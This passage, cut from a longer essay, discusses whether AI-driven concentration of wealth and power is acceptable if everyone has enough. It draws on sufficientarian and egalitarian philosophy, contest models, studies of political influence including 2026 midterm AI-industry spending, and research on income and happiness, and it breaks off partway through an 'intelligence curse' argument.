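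Rewards and punishments stop mattering to someone with enough power, and subordinates hide bad news from them. People willing to do wrong for power are also more likely to get it, and they may come to believe their own excuses. Selfish or cruel motives can then grow stronger. Cotton-Barratt thinks the same applies to companies and states.

An optimist can reply that past rulers were often cruel because they were insecure, short of resources or badly informed, and that a ruler with loyal superintelligent AI need be none of these. 80,000 Hours agrees that a leader who was certain to stay in power would have no rational need to torture dissidents, though spite or fanaticism might still be a motive. Cotton-Barratt also concedes that a ruler with absolute power would no longer need to do wrong to gain more. But security removes only one motive for cruelty and doesn't give the ruler a motive for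 kindness. Honest advice from an AI also helps only if the ruler is willing to listen.

If concentration is harmful because it removes pressure on those in power, a few centres of power could be much better than one. Cotton-Barratt argues that three leading AI projects would have to compete for customers, which would spread useful AI through the rest of society, and that each could punish another that behaved badly. The projects might still collude. A single project that licensed its models to many companies would still be a single point of control, because whoever ran it could withdraw the licences.

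### Whether concentration could make the future safer

The most practical argument for concentration is that it might reduce other risks. As 80,000 Hours explains, a sole AI developer would have no competitors pushing it to neglect safety. A world under one government would have no wars between great powers. If only one actor had the most dangerous capabilities, fewer people could use AI to make biological weapons. Cotton-Barratt, whose essay sets out only the case against centralisation, accepts that centralising might still be the best available option.

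These benefits come only after one side has won. 80,000 Hours says the struggle to win could make rivals more reckless, because they would have so much to lose. It also argues that regulation, international agreements and better safety research could reduce the same risks without a single ruler. Some measures, such as auditing an AI system for hidden goals, make it harder for either the system or its owner to seize power. Overall, 80,000 Hours thinks it is unclear whether concentration would raise or lower the other risks.

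A more speculative argument is that even a dictator might choose to fund what everyone values. Forethought considers a universe with vast numbers of decision-makers who reason in similar ways but are too far away ever to contact. A dictator who treated their own choice as evidence of what the others would choose could see spending on a shared good as part of an enormous joint effort. Power on Earth would then not need to be widely spread. The argument works only if the dictator accepts this unusual theory of rational choice.

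People might also trust a dictator because they expect anyone who reflects for long enough, with superintelligent help, to discover the right values and act on them. Moorhouse and MacAskill found that a surprising number of people who read their drafts believed this. They disagree because they think longer reflection can drive people's values further apart, just as people who walk in different directions from the same spot are much further apart after a hundred miles than after ten metres. Even two people who became utilitarians could disagree about which experiences are best, and so about what to do with a galaxy. If there is an objective moral truth, a dictator might learn it but not care about acting on it. They therefore think that even a well-meaning dictator with centuries to reflect could lose most of the value the future might have had.

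## Whether anyone can have enough power without equal power

If power is a positional good, one person's gain reduces what everyone else's share is worth, so having enough power could mean having nearly as much as anyone else. Sufficientarians and egalitarians may therefore agree about a prosperous society in which a few people hold most of the power, a case that seems bound to divide them.

In an abstract posted on the blog Crooked Timber (*More on Positional Goods*, 2004), the philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift call a good positional if its absolute value to someone depends on where that person ranks among its holders. Their main example is education. A master's degree is worth much more in a job market where everyone else has a bachelor's degree than in one where everyone else has a doctorate. But the pleasure of understanding a subject doesn't depend on other people's degrees,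 so the same good can be positional in one use and not in another.

Sen (1983), in *Poor, Relatively Speaking*, made a related argument about poverty. By a fixed standard, poverty among working-class people in York fell from 31 per cent in 1936 to less than 3 per cent in 1951. Critics thought that standard too low and began to measure poverty against current incomes instead. Sen agreed that the fixed standard was inadequate, but objected that a purely relative one could miss a famine that made everyone poorer in proportion. It could also count someone as poor for being able to buy only one Cadillac a day when the neighbours can buy two.

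Sen resolved this by distinguishing achieving less than others from achieving less in absolute terms because of falling behind them. Adam Smith had observed that in eighteenth-century England even the poorest respectable person would be ashamed to go out without leather shoes. People needed the shoes because others wore them, but the shoes let them appear in public without shame, an ability they either had or lacked. Sen called such abilities capabilities. Having less income than others can therefore leave someone without a capability in absolute terms.

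On Sen's argument, a guaranteed income may have to rise as a society gets richer. In *Positional Goods and Social Equality*, Cass (2023) suggests that a person now needs a smartphone, a credit card and an address to function normally. If banks and employers came to deal mainly with people's AI agents, a capable agent could become necessary too. But the income only has to cover what people need to take part in society. If 100 units are enough for that, then on Sen's argument the weaker group has no complaint about the stronger group having 30,000.

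### Enough of a say

Political influence depends more directly on other people's shares. In *Having enough of a say*, Bengtson and Nielsen (2025) compare Political Equality, the view that everyone should have an equal say, with Political Sufficiency, the view that everyone should have enough of a say. Philosophers usually defend "one person, one vote" by appealing to equality. Bengtson and Nielsen argue that sufficiency supports it just as well, because a person with one vote is a dictator if nobody else has any, but an inferior if everyone else has two.

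Bengtson and Nielsen imagine two self-interested people, A and B, dividing a cake. If the cake is large, a small slice may be enough for anyone. But if A has most of the votes on how to divide it, A decides everything, and B has no influence whether B has 49 per cent of the votes or 1 per cent. Bengtson and Nielsen conclude that when people have an unequal say, someone necessarily has too little.

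That conclusion depends on there being only two voters. If three voters have 49, 49 and 2 per cent of the votes, any two of them make a majority, so the voter with 2 per cent is as useful an ally as either of the others. All three can therefore have equal influence despite their unequal votes. A permanent minority, though, can have no influence at all even when everyone has an equal vote.

A harder case is a country of five million voters in which one person, chosen at random, has a second vote. Everyone else's share of the vote falls by about one part in five million, and it is hard to believe that this leaves them without enough of a say. Political Equality seems to imply that the extra vote is wrong, while Political Sufficiency does not. In another version, the extra vote goes to the only member of a persistent minority. Bengtson and Nielsen reply that this person would still always be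 outvoted, and so might have too little influence even with two votes.

Bengtson and Nielsen's main answer is that if Political Equality justifies "one person, one vote", so does Political Sufficiency. They consider three reasons why an equal say might matter: it lets people protect their interests, govern themselves, or relate as equals. On the first, they argue that if one extra vote among five million makes no real difference to anyone's ability to protect their interests, neither principle gives a reason to object to it. If it does make a difference, it does so at the other voters' expense and leaves them without a sufficient opportunity to protect themselves, so it violates Political Sufficiency too. Bengtson and Nielsen argue in the same way about the other two reasons.

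The second half of this argument is weaker than the first. If a good is positional, other people's gains reduce the value of a person's share, but they don't necessarily make it insufficient. Someone with a 48 per cent chance of getting their way against a rival's 52 per cent may still have a good enough chance.

### Equally powerless

Bengtson and Nielsen also give reasons to prefer sufficiency. The first is that Political Equality cannot explain why giving everyone a vote is better than giving nobody one. They borrow a case from Adam Lovett and Jake Zuehl, in which a deity creates an algorithm that turns facts about a society into perfectly just laws. Political Equality is satisfied because everyone equally lacks a say. It would also be satisfied under a superintelligent governor that answered to no one. An egalitarian can reply that people should have a say and that it should be equal,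 but Bengtson and Nielsen suspect that the claim that people should have a say is sufficientarian.

Their second reason compares two unequal voting systems. In the first, everybody has one vote except one person, who has two. In the second, everybody has two votes except one person, who has one. The second seems worse because it singles somebody out for a lesser say, yet the votes are just as unequal in both. An egalitarian could explain the difference by counting how many people have more votes than each disadvantaged voter, which is one person in the first case and everybody else in the second. But by that measure, a dictatorship in which only one person has a vote is no worse than the first case. An egalitarian could avoid this result by also comparing how many votes each person has, since two votes are only twice as many as one, while a dictator's single vote is infinitely more than none.

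The third and most persuasive reason is simplicity. If a country excludes women from politics, a sufficientarian can object that women lack something they are entitled to, just as hungry people do. An egalitarian must also explain why votes should be distributed equally when food need not be. If the explanation is that votes are positional, meaning that the influence a vote gives someone depends on how many votes others have, then the underlying concern is how much influence each person has in absolute terms.

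Sufficiency also has the awkward implication that equal votes may not give anyone enough power in a very large electorate, because each vote counts for less as the electorate grows. Bengtson and Nielsen accept this and suggest that there may be a limit to how large a democracy can justifiably be.

### Mistaking exclusion for inequality

Adrian Blau warns that political theorists often confuse equality claims with sufficiency claims. Thomas Christiano, for example, defends an equal say partly by describing people whose judgement others never take seriously. These people have no influence as well as less than others, so the example doesn't show whether the problem is having too little or having less than others. People may mind much less if others listen to them but give their views less weight. Blau notes that some voters know their electoral system gives them unequal influence and don't lose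 their self-respect over it.

According to Blau, David Estlund makes the opposite mistake. Estlund criticises political equality by comparing a debate in which one speaker has 50 minutes and the other has 60 with a debate in which each has 2. The unequal debate is better, but the problem with the equal one is that 2 minutes is too short. Blau thinks most theorists would prefer 40 minutes each to either debate.

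Blau accepts that political power is partly positional. If graduates had three votes and everyone else had two, non-graduates could express more preferences than they can now but would have less influence over the result. But he denies that such a loss always leaves people with too little power, since a small enough aristocracy with extra votes could still lose every election.

The same confusion can affect judgements about AI. If a few owners of AI systems rule a population that has no say, the population has both less influence than the owners and too little influence, so an objection to this future doesn't settle which view is right. A better test would be a society in which ordinary voters can still remove a government and get proposals onto the ballot, but the owners of AI can get proposals onto the ballot ten times more easily. An egalitarian would object to the difference itself, while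 a sufficientarian would object only if it left other people's chances too low.

### Relating as equals or well enough

A similar dispute concerns how people treat one another. In *Relational Justice*, Bengtson and Nielsen develop relational sufficientarianism, the view that a society is just only if its members regard and treat one another as having sufficiently high standing. On this view, people must respect everyone's dignity as a person and accept that other people's lives matter as much as their own, but they needn't treat one another as social equals.

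Bengtson and Nielsen imagine two ways a society of equals could deteriorate. In one, people come to treat everyone, including themselves, as beasts without dignity. In the other, they still respect each other as persons, but educated people shut others out of their circles and beautiful people pity the less attractive. The second society is clearly better, even though only the first remains equal. But the second still seems worse than the original, so Bengtson and Nielsen favour a mixed view, on which some relationships require equality and others require only sufficient standing. This would explain why a university teacher's authority over a student needn't be unjust.

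Cass argues that sufficiency cannot replace equality in citizenship. Some goods are "position-sensitive", meaning that their value depends on how much others have, as the value of a degree does in the job market. Freiman (2014), in *Priority and Position*, argues that economic growth can help people who have less of these goods, for instance by creating more good jobs. Other goods are "position-defined", meaning that they consist in a rank, like first place in a race. Cass puts civic status in this group. However rich a country becomes, people whom its institutions rank below others are still second-class citizens, so having enough civic status means having equal civic status. Cass suggests that a boss's authority over an employee may seem harmless only because people assume that the two are equal citizens and that the boss's powers are limited.

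This argument is stronger against unequal legal status than against unequal influence. If AI owners had extra votes, they would rank above other citizens by law. If they had equal rights but more influence, the case would be less clear, because Cass allows equal citizens to differ somewhat in wealth and esteem.

### Three rules for a contest

How close a side must come to equal power to have enough depends partly on how resources turn into success. Economists describe this with contest success functions, formulas that calculate each side's chance of winning from the resources each commits. *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) applies them to military combat, election campaigns, industrial disputes and lawsuits.

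The best-known formula for a side's chance of winning comes from Gordon Tullock's "Efficient Rent-Seeking" (1980). In its simplest form, a side that commits x units against a rival's y wins with probability x/(x + y), so only the ratio matters. In Hirshleifer's alternative, the probability depends on the difference between the two commitments. One version is 1/(1 + e^(k(y − x))), where k sets how much each unit of difference matters. A third possibility is a fixed threshold, where a side succeeds if it has a certain amount, whatever its rival has.

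The table shows how the weaker side does under each rule if both sides commit everything. Here k is set so that 1 unit against 3 gives a 25 per cent chance, and the threshold is 10 units.

| Rule | 1 against 3 | 100 against 300 | 100 against 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio | 25% | 25% | 0.3% |
| Difference | 25% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| Fixed threshold | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |

Under the ratio rule, the weaker side keeps its 25 per cent chance if both sides grow at the same rate. Under the difference rule, its chance falls because the gap between the sides widens. Doubling both sides, from 1 and 3 units to 2 and 6, cuts the chance to 10 per cent, and a hundredfold increase, which widens the gap from 2 units to 200, cuts it almost to zero. The chance stays at 25 per cent only if both sides gain the same number of units, for example by growing to 98 and 100.

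Advertising, lobbying and campaign spending probably come closest to the ratio rule, because each side's message competes with the other's for attention. Open battle is closer to the difference rule, since a much larger force can overwhelm a smaller one, and Hirshleifer considered this rule consistent with military experience. The threshold rule fits power over nature, such as the ability to heat a home or cure an infection, and some protections against other people. The right to a court hearing protects a prisoner as well against a rich jailer as against a poor one, provided money cannot sway the judge. A country that could retaliate with nuclear weapons after any attack might be similarly protected. Many contests mix the rules. A litigant first needs a competent lawyer, which is a threshold, but may then face an opponent who can afford to prolong the case for years.

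Contests also differ in how decisive an advantage is. The general form of Tullock's formula raises both commitments to a power r, so the side that commits x against y has a x^r/(x^r + y^r) chance of winning. A higher r favours the larger side more. As r grows without limit, the larger side's chance of winning approaches certainty, which is the situation in the vote over the cake, where A always wins. The next table shows how much the weaker side needs, as a fraction of what the stronger side has, for a given chance of winning.

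| Chance that counts as enough | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 11% | 33% |
| 25% | 11% | 33% | 58% |
| 40% | 44% | 67% | 82% |
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Under the ratio rule, having enough power means having some fraction of what the other side has. Blau calls this a relativarian claim. The fraction approaches full equality only if the contest is very decisive or if nothing less than an even chance counts as enough. But 100 units are only 0.3 per cent of 30,000, which is too little to meet any standard in the table. Sufficientarians can therefore accept moderate inequality of this kind of power, but not the inequality in the invented society.

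The rule also affects whether levelling down helps people with less. Brighouse and Swift claim that it does for positional goods. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, replies with a case in which ten people compete for three attractive jobs, which go to the three with the most education. Reducing the leaders' education without changing anyone's rank doesn't change who gets the jobs or how many jobs there are. The objection works because rank alone decides the result. Under the ratio rule, any reduction in the stronger side's resources improves the weaker side's chance. Tyssedal accepts that levelling down campaign donations can make sense, because elections should be decided by programmes and candidates rather than money.

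### When a richer rival doesn't matter

The calculations so far assume that each side spends everything it has, but people rarely do that for a limited prize. Suppose winning a lawsuit is worth 40 units to each side, and Tullock's simple formula gives each side's chance of winning. If both sides maximise their expected gain after costs, each spends 10 units and wins half the time. The richer side could spend 20 and raise its chance to two-thirds, but its expected gain after costs would fall from 10 units to under 7. In a contest like this, being able to spend 10 units matters more than having as much as the other side, so someone with 100 units can compete on even terms with an opponent who has 30,000, but someone with 1 unit cannot.

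This protection fails if the richer side is willing to pay more to win. Suppose winning is worth 12,000 units to the richer side, 300 times what it is worth to the weaker side. The richer side then does best to spend about 40 units, and the weaker side does best to spend almost nothing. The weaker side's chance of winning again falls to one in 301, even though the richer side spends only about a thousandth of its fortune. Very rich people may well be willing to pay this much more for a victory, because money means less to them. The prize may also be very large, such as control of a government.

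A legal limit on spending can restore the protection. If neither side may spend more than 50 units on an election, both groups can afford the maximum, and each has an even chance. In this case, the protection requires equal spending but not equal wealth.

Growth can also help the weaker group if the thing at stake grows. Hirshleifer notes that a contest success function can represent a share of a prize as well as a chance of winning it. If the weaker group's share falls from a quarter to one part in 301, the group still gets more than before if the prize grows more than about 75-fold. The profits of a new industry could grow that much, but the right to govern a particular country couldn't, because there is only one government to control.

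### Wealth used for consumption and for control

When people use wealth for consumption, the dispute between sufficientarians and egalitarians largely remains, because the stronger group's wealth doesn't reduce what 100 units can buy unless its spending raises prices. Someone who thinks unequal holdings are bad in themselves can still object to the gap, and a sufficientarian can deny that it matters. Sen's argument bears on how much income people need, but it doesn't settle this disagreement.

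Cass thinks people with less wealth could keep their self-respect and their place in society if money bought only consumer goods, not political influence or far better education and health care. Cass quotes Adam Smith, who thought something like this had once happened, when commerce led the rich to give up their power for "trinkets and baubles".

Most of the dispute disappears when people use wealth for control and the gap is very large. Bengtson and Nielsen accept that giving everyone enough political influence may require at least roughly equal money, even if much less would be enough for other purposes. They and an egalitarian could both object to a ratio of 300 to 1 but disagree about 3 to 1, which gives the weaker side a one-in-four chance of winning under the simple ratio rule. Adam Lovett would object even to a schoolteacher's slight advantage over a poorer neighbour, whereas a sufficientarian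 could accept both that advantage and the 3 to 1 ratio.

AI makes it harder to keep the two uses apart. The rich people Smith described gave up power when they spent their money on luxuries, but the owner of a large AI company could buy every luxury and still have most of the fortune left to spend on persuasion or security. An owner can also sell a yacht to pay for a political campaign, so a sufficientarian can treat a fortune as harmless consumption only while something prevents that exchange.

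## What wealth gaps do above a guaranteed minimum

Sufficientarians who think gaps above a floor are harmless face two factual objections, that wealth buys political influence even where nobody is poor and that other people's wealth makes comfortable people less happy. Researchers have collected a good deal of evidence on both, but nearly all of it concerns people far less rich than the owners of the largest AI companies.

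### Whose wishes become law

"Testing Theories of American Politics" (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, is the best-known study of political influence. They took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans about specific policy changes, and checked whether the government made each change within four years. They compared the wishes of people in the middle of the income distribution with those of people at the 90th percentile, who stood in for the economic elite, and with the positions of 43 interest groups. With all three considered together, the estimated effect of middle-income support was close to zero (0.03), against 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for the interest groups. A change happened about 18 per cent of the time if one in five affluent people favoured it, and about 45 per cent of the time if four in five did.

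However, the affluent and the middle mostly want the same things. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien reanalysed the data in *When do the Rich Win?* and found that majorities of both groups agreed on 89.6 per cent of the policies. Of the 185 on which they disagreed, the affluent got their way on 98 and the middle on 87, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The affluent had a clearer advantage in getting policies changed. The government adopted 37 per cent of the changes that only the affluent wanted, compared with 26 per cent of those that only the middle wanted. People at the 10th percentile did somewhat worse than either group, mainly because the other two groups blocked changes that these poorer people favoured.

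In *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, Enns (2026) makes a more basic criticism. Gilens had earlier looked only at policies on which two income groups' support differed by more than ten percentage points. Enns argues that this restriction produced Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within two sets of cases disappears when the sets are combined.

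Suppose some policy changes have more support among the affluent than among the poor. Of these, 30 per cent pass when 30 per cent of poor people support them, and 40 per cent pass when 50 per cent do. Other changes have more support among the poor. Of these, 20 per cent pass when 50 per cent of poor people support them, and 30 per cent pass when 70 per cent do. In both groups, changes are more likely to pass when more poor people support them. But if a researcher pools equal numbers from each group, 30 per cent of changes pass at every level of support, so poor people's wishes appear to make no difference.

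When Enns corrected for this, the estimated effect of poor people's support rose from 0.02 to 0.33, and that of affluent people's support fell from 0.46 to 0.31. This doesn't show that the two groups have equal influence, because the corrected method also found that the poor had influence when Enns simulated a government that responded only to the affluent. It did so because the two groups' preferences are so similar. Gilens and Page's 2014 estimates used a different method that included all the policies at once, but Enns finds that they depend heavily on an assumption about survey error that nobody can check. The data therefore can't show which income group the government follows.

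Even after the correction, changes that the affluent favour more than the poor do are more likely to pass. In a published exchange with Enns, Gelman (2026), in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”*, suggested that this is close to what people meant by saying that the rich have more say. Enns doubts that this always benefits the affluent. In 1986, 17 per cent of affluent people and 6 per cent of poor people wanted to cut Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, by $700 million. Most affluent people opposed the cut, so a better chance of it passing would hardly have helped them.

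Even if governments followed only the affluent, other people would often get what they wanted. Enns (2015), in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, argued that policy can end up about where it would if politicians listened only to people with middle incomes. Gilens (2015) replied in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, and Gilens and Page had already accepted that ordinary citizens often get the policies they want without having caused them. Someone who judges politics only by what people receive has little reason to object to this, but a republican like Pettit would object strongly, because people who get their way only when the powerful happen to agree are in much the same position as a slave with an easygoing master.

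The overlap between what affluent and middle-income people want is also a poor safeguard against AI-driven concentration. A family at the 90th percentile and one in the middle both live mainly on wages, so they have similar reasons to want good schools and low unemployment. But if the owners of AI systems live on capital and everyone else lives on transfers, the two groups will have opposite interests in how heavily the state taxes capital.

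### Testing Lovett's claim about donations

On Adam Lovett's Power View, wealth gaps are objectionable even where money cannot buy policy. He thinks governments could largely solve the separate problem of money buying political influence. *Wealth, Power, and Equality* proposes banning private donations to politicians and restricting lobbying, and says money buys much less political influence in Sweden than in the United States.

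Sweden is an awkward example because it doesn't cap private donations to parties. Its parties depend mainly on public funding, so private money matters less. The evidence Lovett cites is also indirect. In one of his two sources, a 2008 article, Neil Malhotra studied whether public funding made state elections in Arizona and Maine more competitive. Closer elections may make politicians more responsive to voters, but Malhotra did not measure whose wishes became law.

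Researchers using Gilens's method have found that political influence is not much more equal in northern Europe, where campaign money plays a smaller role. This suggests that campaign money is not the main cause of unequal influence. In Germany, Lea Elsässer, Svenja Hense and Armin Schäfer matched more than 700 survey questions from 1980 to 2013 with later government decisions. Decisions tended to follow the opinions of the rich, and had no relationship, or a negative one, with those of the poor. Mathisen, Schakel and colleagues, in *Unequal Responsiveness and Government Partisanship in Northwest Europe*, found that policy favoured the affluent in Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden.

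At face value, these results count against Lovett because they suggest that better-off people have other routes to influence. Politicians may share their education and social circle, for instance, or fear that businesses will invest elsewhere. But much of this research has the same weaknesses as the American work. Enns criticises several of the European studies, some for analysing only policies on which the groups disagree. Others use the size of the disagreement to explain the outcome, which he says can also mislead. The most direct test would be to compare countries before and after a ban on donations using a common measure, but researchers have not done this.

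Lovett's claim is therefore plausible but unproven. Limits on donations probably reduce what money can buy, but there isn't good evidence that they remove most of the advantage. They would also have to cover more than gifts to politicians, because the United States already limits how much a person may give to a candidate, and most very large contributions go to super PACs instead. These committees can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't give the money to candidates or coordinate with them.

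### Very large fortunes and the 2026 midterms

Surveys provide almost no evidence about the influence of billionaires. A family at the 90th percentile earned just over $155,000 in 2022, which Enns notes is about what two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, might earn together. In *Affluence and Influence*, Gilens (2012) acknowledged that ordinary surveys reach too few truly rich people to measure their views, though the little evidence available suggested their views were somewhat more extreme than those of the affluent. Gelman finds it hard to imagine that influence doesn't rise a lot between the 90th percentile and the very top, and Enns agrees. They may well be right, but they are relying on judgement rather than data.

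The 2026 US midterm elections give some idea of what much larger sums can buy. Two networks of AI-industry committees took opposite sides on regulation. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports their totals and results as of early November, when two races involving one of the networks, Leading the Future, were still undecided.

| Network | Aim | Spending | Candidates elected |
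|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, whose backers include OpenAI's president and the investor Marc Andreessen | Light federal regulation | At least $54 million | 41 of 48 |
| Public First, whose backers include Anthropic's chief executive | Stricter regulation | More than $63 million | 10 of 17 |

The success rates are a poor measure of what the money achieved, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. Shortly before the election, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law. According to NDTV Profit, Public First spent $15 million supporting Bores and Leading the Future spent $8 million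 opposing him. Bores lost, although the side supporting him had spent nearly twice as much.

Elon Musk spent far more than both networks combined. Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates* (2026) reports that only two of the 40 candidates he supported with at least $100,000 won. At least $215 million went towards a Senate race in Texas, where his candidate received just under 43 per cent of the vote. The Republican Party and its three main super PACs raised $2.1 billion, compared with $1.4 billion for their Democratic counterparts, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*, but the Republicans still lost heavily. Voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran, and the president's party usually loses seats in midterms.

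These results count against the idea that the richer side can simply buy an election. The simplest contest formula sets each side's chance of winning equal to its share of the spending and leaves out what voters care about. Large donations can even help the other side. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes how Democrats campaigned against the technology industry and won in places such as Texas and South Carolina. In South Carolina, which Donald Trump had won by 18 points, a committee linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican senator who lost.

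But winning a well-publicised election is probably one of the hardest things to do with political money, and stopping a law is easier. A bill has to pass both houses of Congress, and as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out, AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. An industry that persuades 41 of the 100 senators can therefore block it. Money can also influence which proposals reach a vote, and that influence wouldn't show up in election results or in surveys about existing proposals. Even so, donors don't always get the support they pay for. Leading the Future spent over $2 million helping the Florida Republican Byron Donalds, who then came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders opposed.

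The $486 million was also a very small cost to Musk, about 0.05 per cent of the $890 billion he was worth at the start of December. For a household with $200,000, the same proportion would be about $110. Musk has said that he would spend less if he could do it again, but he could afford to spend this much at every election for the rest of his life, even if it never worked. Being able to keep trying raises the chance of success. If each attempt to influence an important decision had an independent 5 per cent chance of working, someone who made 20 attempts would have a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

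This is why the political objection is serious for sufficientarians, and two of them accept much of it. In *What's Wrong With Extreme Wealth?*, Axelsen and Nielsen argue that extreme wealth makes existing injustices worse. They set no exact line, but suggest that people with more than about $5 million clearly count as extremely wealthy. A fortune of that size includes money its owner doesn't really need, so keeping it is harder to justify while others lack enough. It may also let its owner change rules in ways that produce more wealth, which then pays for more influence. Axelsen and Nielsen concede that this last concern would shrink considerably if spending by the very rich turned out to have little effect on other people's opportunities.

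The midterms are some evidence for that more hopeful possibility, but they show only how money works while politicians need votes. AI could also give wealthy people ways to influence politics without donations, such as controlling the assistants voters use to learn about politics. Neither the surveys nor the election results measure that kind of influence.

### Other people's incomes and happiness

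The second objection would matter even if nobody could turn money into power. In "Neighbors as Negatives" (2005), the economist Erzo Luttmer compared the self-reported happiness of Americans with similar incomes who lived in richer or poorer areas. Those with richer neighbours were less happy, especially if they socialised more with their neighbours. A rise in neighbours' earnings lowered happiness about as much as an equal fall in a person's own income.

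If that held everywhere, economic growth that raised everyone's income equally would make nobody happier. The economist Richard Easterlin had suggested something similar in 1974. He observed that richer people were happier than poorer people in the same country, but countries did not seem to become happier as they grew richer. Both observations make sense if happiness depends on comparison.

Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers challenged this in 2008 with data from many more countries. People in rich countries were more satisfied with their lives than people in poor ones, by about as much as the relationship between income and satisfaction within countries would predict. If only national rank mattered, people in the middle of a rich country would be as satisfied as people in the middle of a poor one. In a 2013 paper, they also found no income beyond which more money stopped being associated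 with greater satisfaction.

Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton found in 2010 that day-to-day happiness seemed to stop rising at a household income of about $75,000. Matthew Killingsworth later found no such limit in a study that asked more than 33,000 employed Americans at random moments how they felt. In 2023 Killingsworth, Kahneman and Barbara Mellers reanalysed the data and found that, for roughly the least happy fifth of people, happiness rose with income until about $100,000 and then levelled off. For most others it kept rising, and among the happiest it rose faster above that point. Killingsworth reported in 2024 that people worth millions or billions of dollars were considerably more satisfied than people earning $100,000, though very rich people who answer surveys may not be typical.

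These studies of a person's own income cannot separate its effect from the effect of rank, because a richer person in a given country usually also ranks higher. In 2001 it became easy to look up any Norwegian's income online in public tax records, which made it possible to study the effect of comparison alone. Ricardo Perez-Truglia found in 2020 that the happiness gap between richer and poorer Norwegians grew by 29 per cent after this change, even though it had not affected what anyone earned. David Card and colleagues reported a similar effect in 2012, after telling University of California employees about a website that listed their colleagues' pay. Employees who earned less than was typical for their workplace became less satisfied with their jobs, while those who earned more did not become more satisfied.

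Comparison with others therefore affects happiness, but Luttmer's estimate of the effect is at the high end. Living in an unequal society also seems to do less harm than many people assume. In a 2025 analysis of 168 studies covering more than 11 million people, Nicolas Sommet and colleagues found that people in more unequal places did not report lower wellbeing overall.

The effect of AI fortunes on other people's life satisfaction depends on whom those people compare themselves with. Suppose each doubling of a person's own income adds 0.3 points to their life satisfaction on a ten-point scale, and each doubling of their comparison group's income subtracts some fraction of those 0.3 points. The table applies these assumptions to the invented society's weaker group, which goes from 1 unit to 100 while the stronger group goes from 3 to 30,000.

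| Strength of comparison | They compare with their own group | They compare with the stronger group |
|---|---|---|
| None | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Half as strong as own income | +1.0 | 0 |
| As strong as own income | 0 | −2.0 |

The weaker group is worse off only in the bottom right-hand cell, which assumes that comparison effects are as strong as Luttmer found and that people compare themselves with the very rich. However, Luttmer's subjects lived near the people whose earnings he measured. Few people live near a billionaire, and someone who envies a neighbour may give little thought to billionaires.

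The result also changes if people care about their rank rather than the size of the gap. Christopher Boyce, Gordon Brown and Simon Moore (2010) found that British people's life satisfaction depended on how their income ranked against others', and that income itself had no further effect. By that measure, the weaker group loses nothing when the stronger group pulls further ahead, because it was already in second place, and it gains nothing from becoming a hundred times richer. A fortune that grows from $1 billion to $1 trillion moves very few people down the ranking. Most people's ranks could change much more if AI replaced some professions before others, so that accountants, for example, fell behind nurses.

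No study has observed a hundredfold rise in income, so extrapolating these results to one is risky. Still, they give sufficientarians a fairly good answer to the second objection. If everyone is secure and the rich live elsewhere, comparison alone seems unlikely to cancel out the benefit of much higher incomes. Sufficientarians can add that feeling worse after seeing someone else's wealth doesn't mean having too little, unless the comparison also makes people lose self-respect or standing with others.

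### What people choose when they don't know their place

Experiments have also tested which rule people would pick for distributing income. Rawls argued that people who didn't know their place in society would choose to make the worst-off as well off as possible. The political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer tested this in the 1980s with groups of five students in the United States, Canada and Poland. Each group discussed four principles and tried to agree on one. The experimenters then randomly assigned its members to income classes and paid them according to the chosen principle.

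| Principle | Share of groups choosing it |
|---|---|
| Highest average income, above a guaranteed floor | 78% |
| Highest average income | 12% |
| Highest average income, with a limit on the gap between top and bottom | 9% |
| Highest possible income for the worst-off | 1% |

Most groups wanted a floor and were willing to let incomes above it vary. Fewer than one in ten chose the option of limiting the gap instead. This looks like strong support for sufficientarians. Under the principle most groups chose, with a floor of 10 units, the society of 100 and 30,000, whose average is 15,050, would rank above one in which everybody had 10,000. The ranking would be reversed under Rawls's principle.

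Later work has also found a preference for a floor, but the results were less one-sided. Grzegorz Lissowski, Tadeusz Tyszka and Włodzimierz Okrasa (1991) found that Polish groups also tended to choose it. Philip Michelbach and colleagues (2003) asked Americans to judge a series of income distributions without discussing them in a group. Most weighed several considerations, and a considerable minority gave priority to the worst-off, as Rawls had predicted. The original groups may have settled on the floor partly because it was an easy compromise between people who wanted a high average and people who worried about ending up at the bottom.

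The experiments are also a weak guide to very large gaps. In the sample distributions that Frohlich and Oppenheimer showed participants, yearly incomes ran from $12,000 to $32,000, a ratio of less than three to one. People who see no need to limit a gap of that size might well want to limit one of 300 to 1. A participant who drew the highest income also could not use it to lower the floor, change the principle or give the other four orders, whereas the owner of an AI fortune might be able to do all three.

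## Whether a guaranteed minimum lasts once labour has lost its value

A guaranteed income protects people only while someone keeps paying it. A sufficientarian who cares only about material needs could accept a society in which the owners of AI govern as they like, provided they keep everyone comfortable. But if a guaranteed minimum lasts only when the people who rely on it keep some power, that sufficientarian has to care about power too, at least as a means of securing the minimum.

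### Why governments might stop investing in people

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people for two reasons. People bring in money as workers and taxpayers, and they can threaten their rulers' hold on power by voting or revolting. Advanced AI could remove the first reason in several steps:

1. Most governments live largely on taxes on what their people earn, produce and spend. Money spent on schools, roads and honest courts partly pays for itself, because it makes people more productive.
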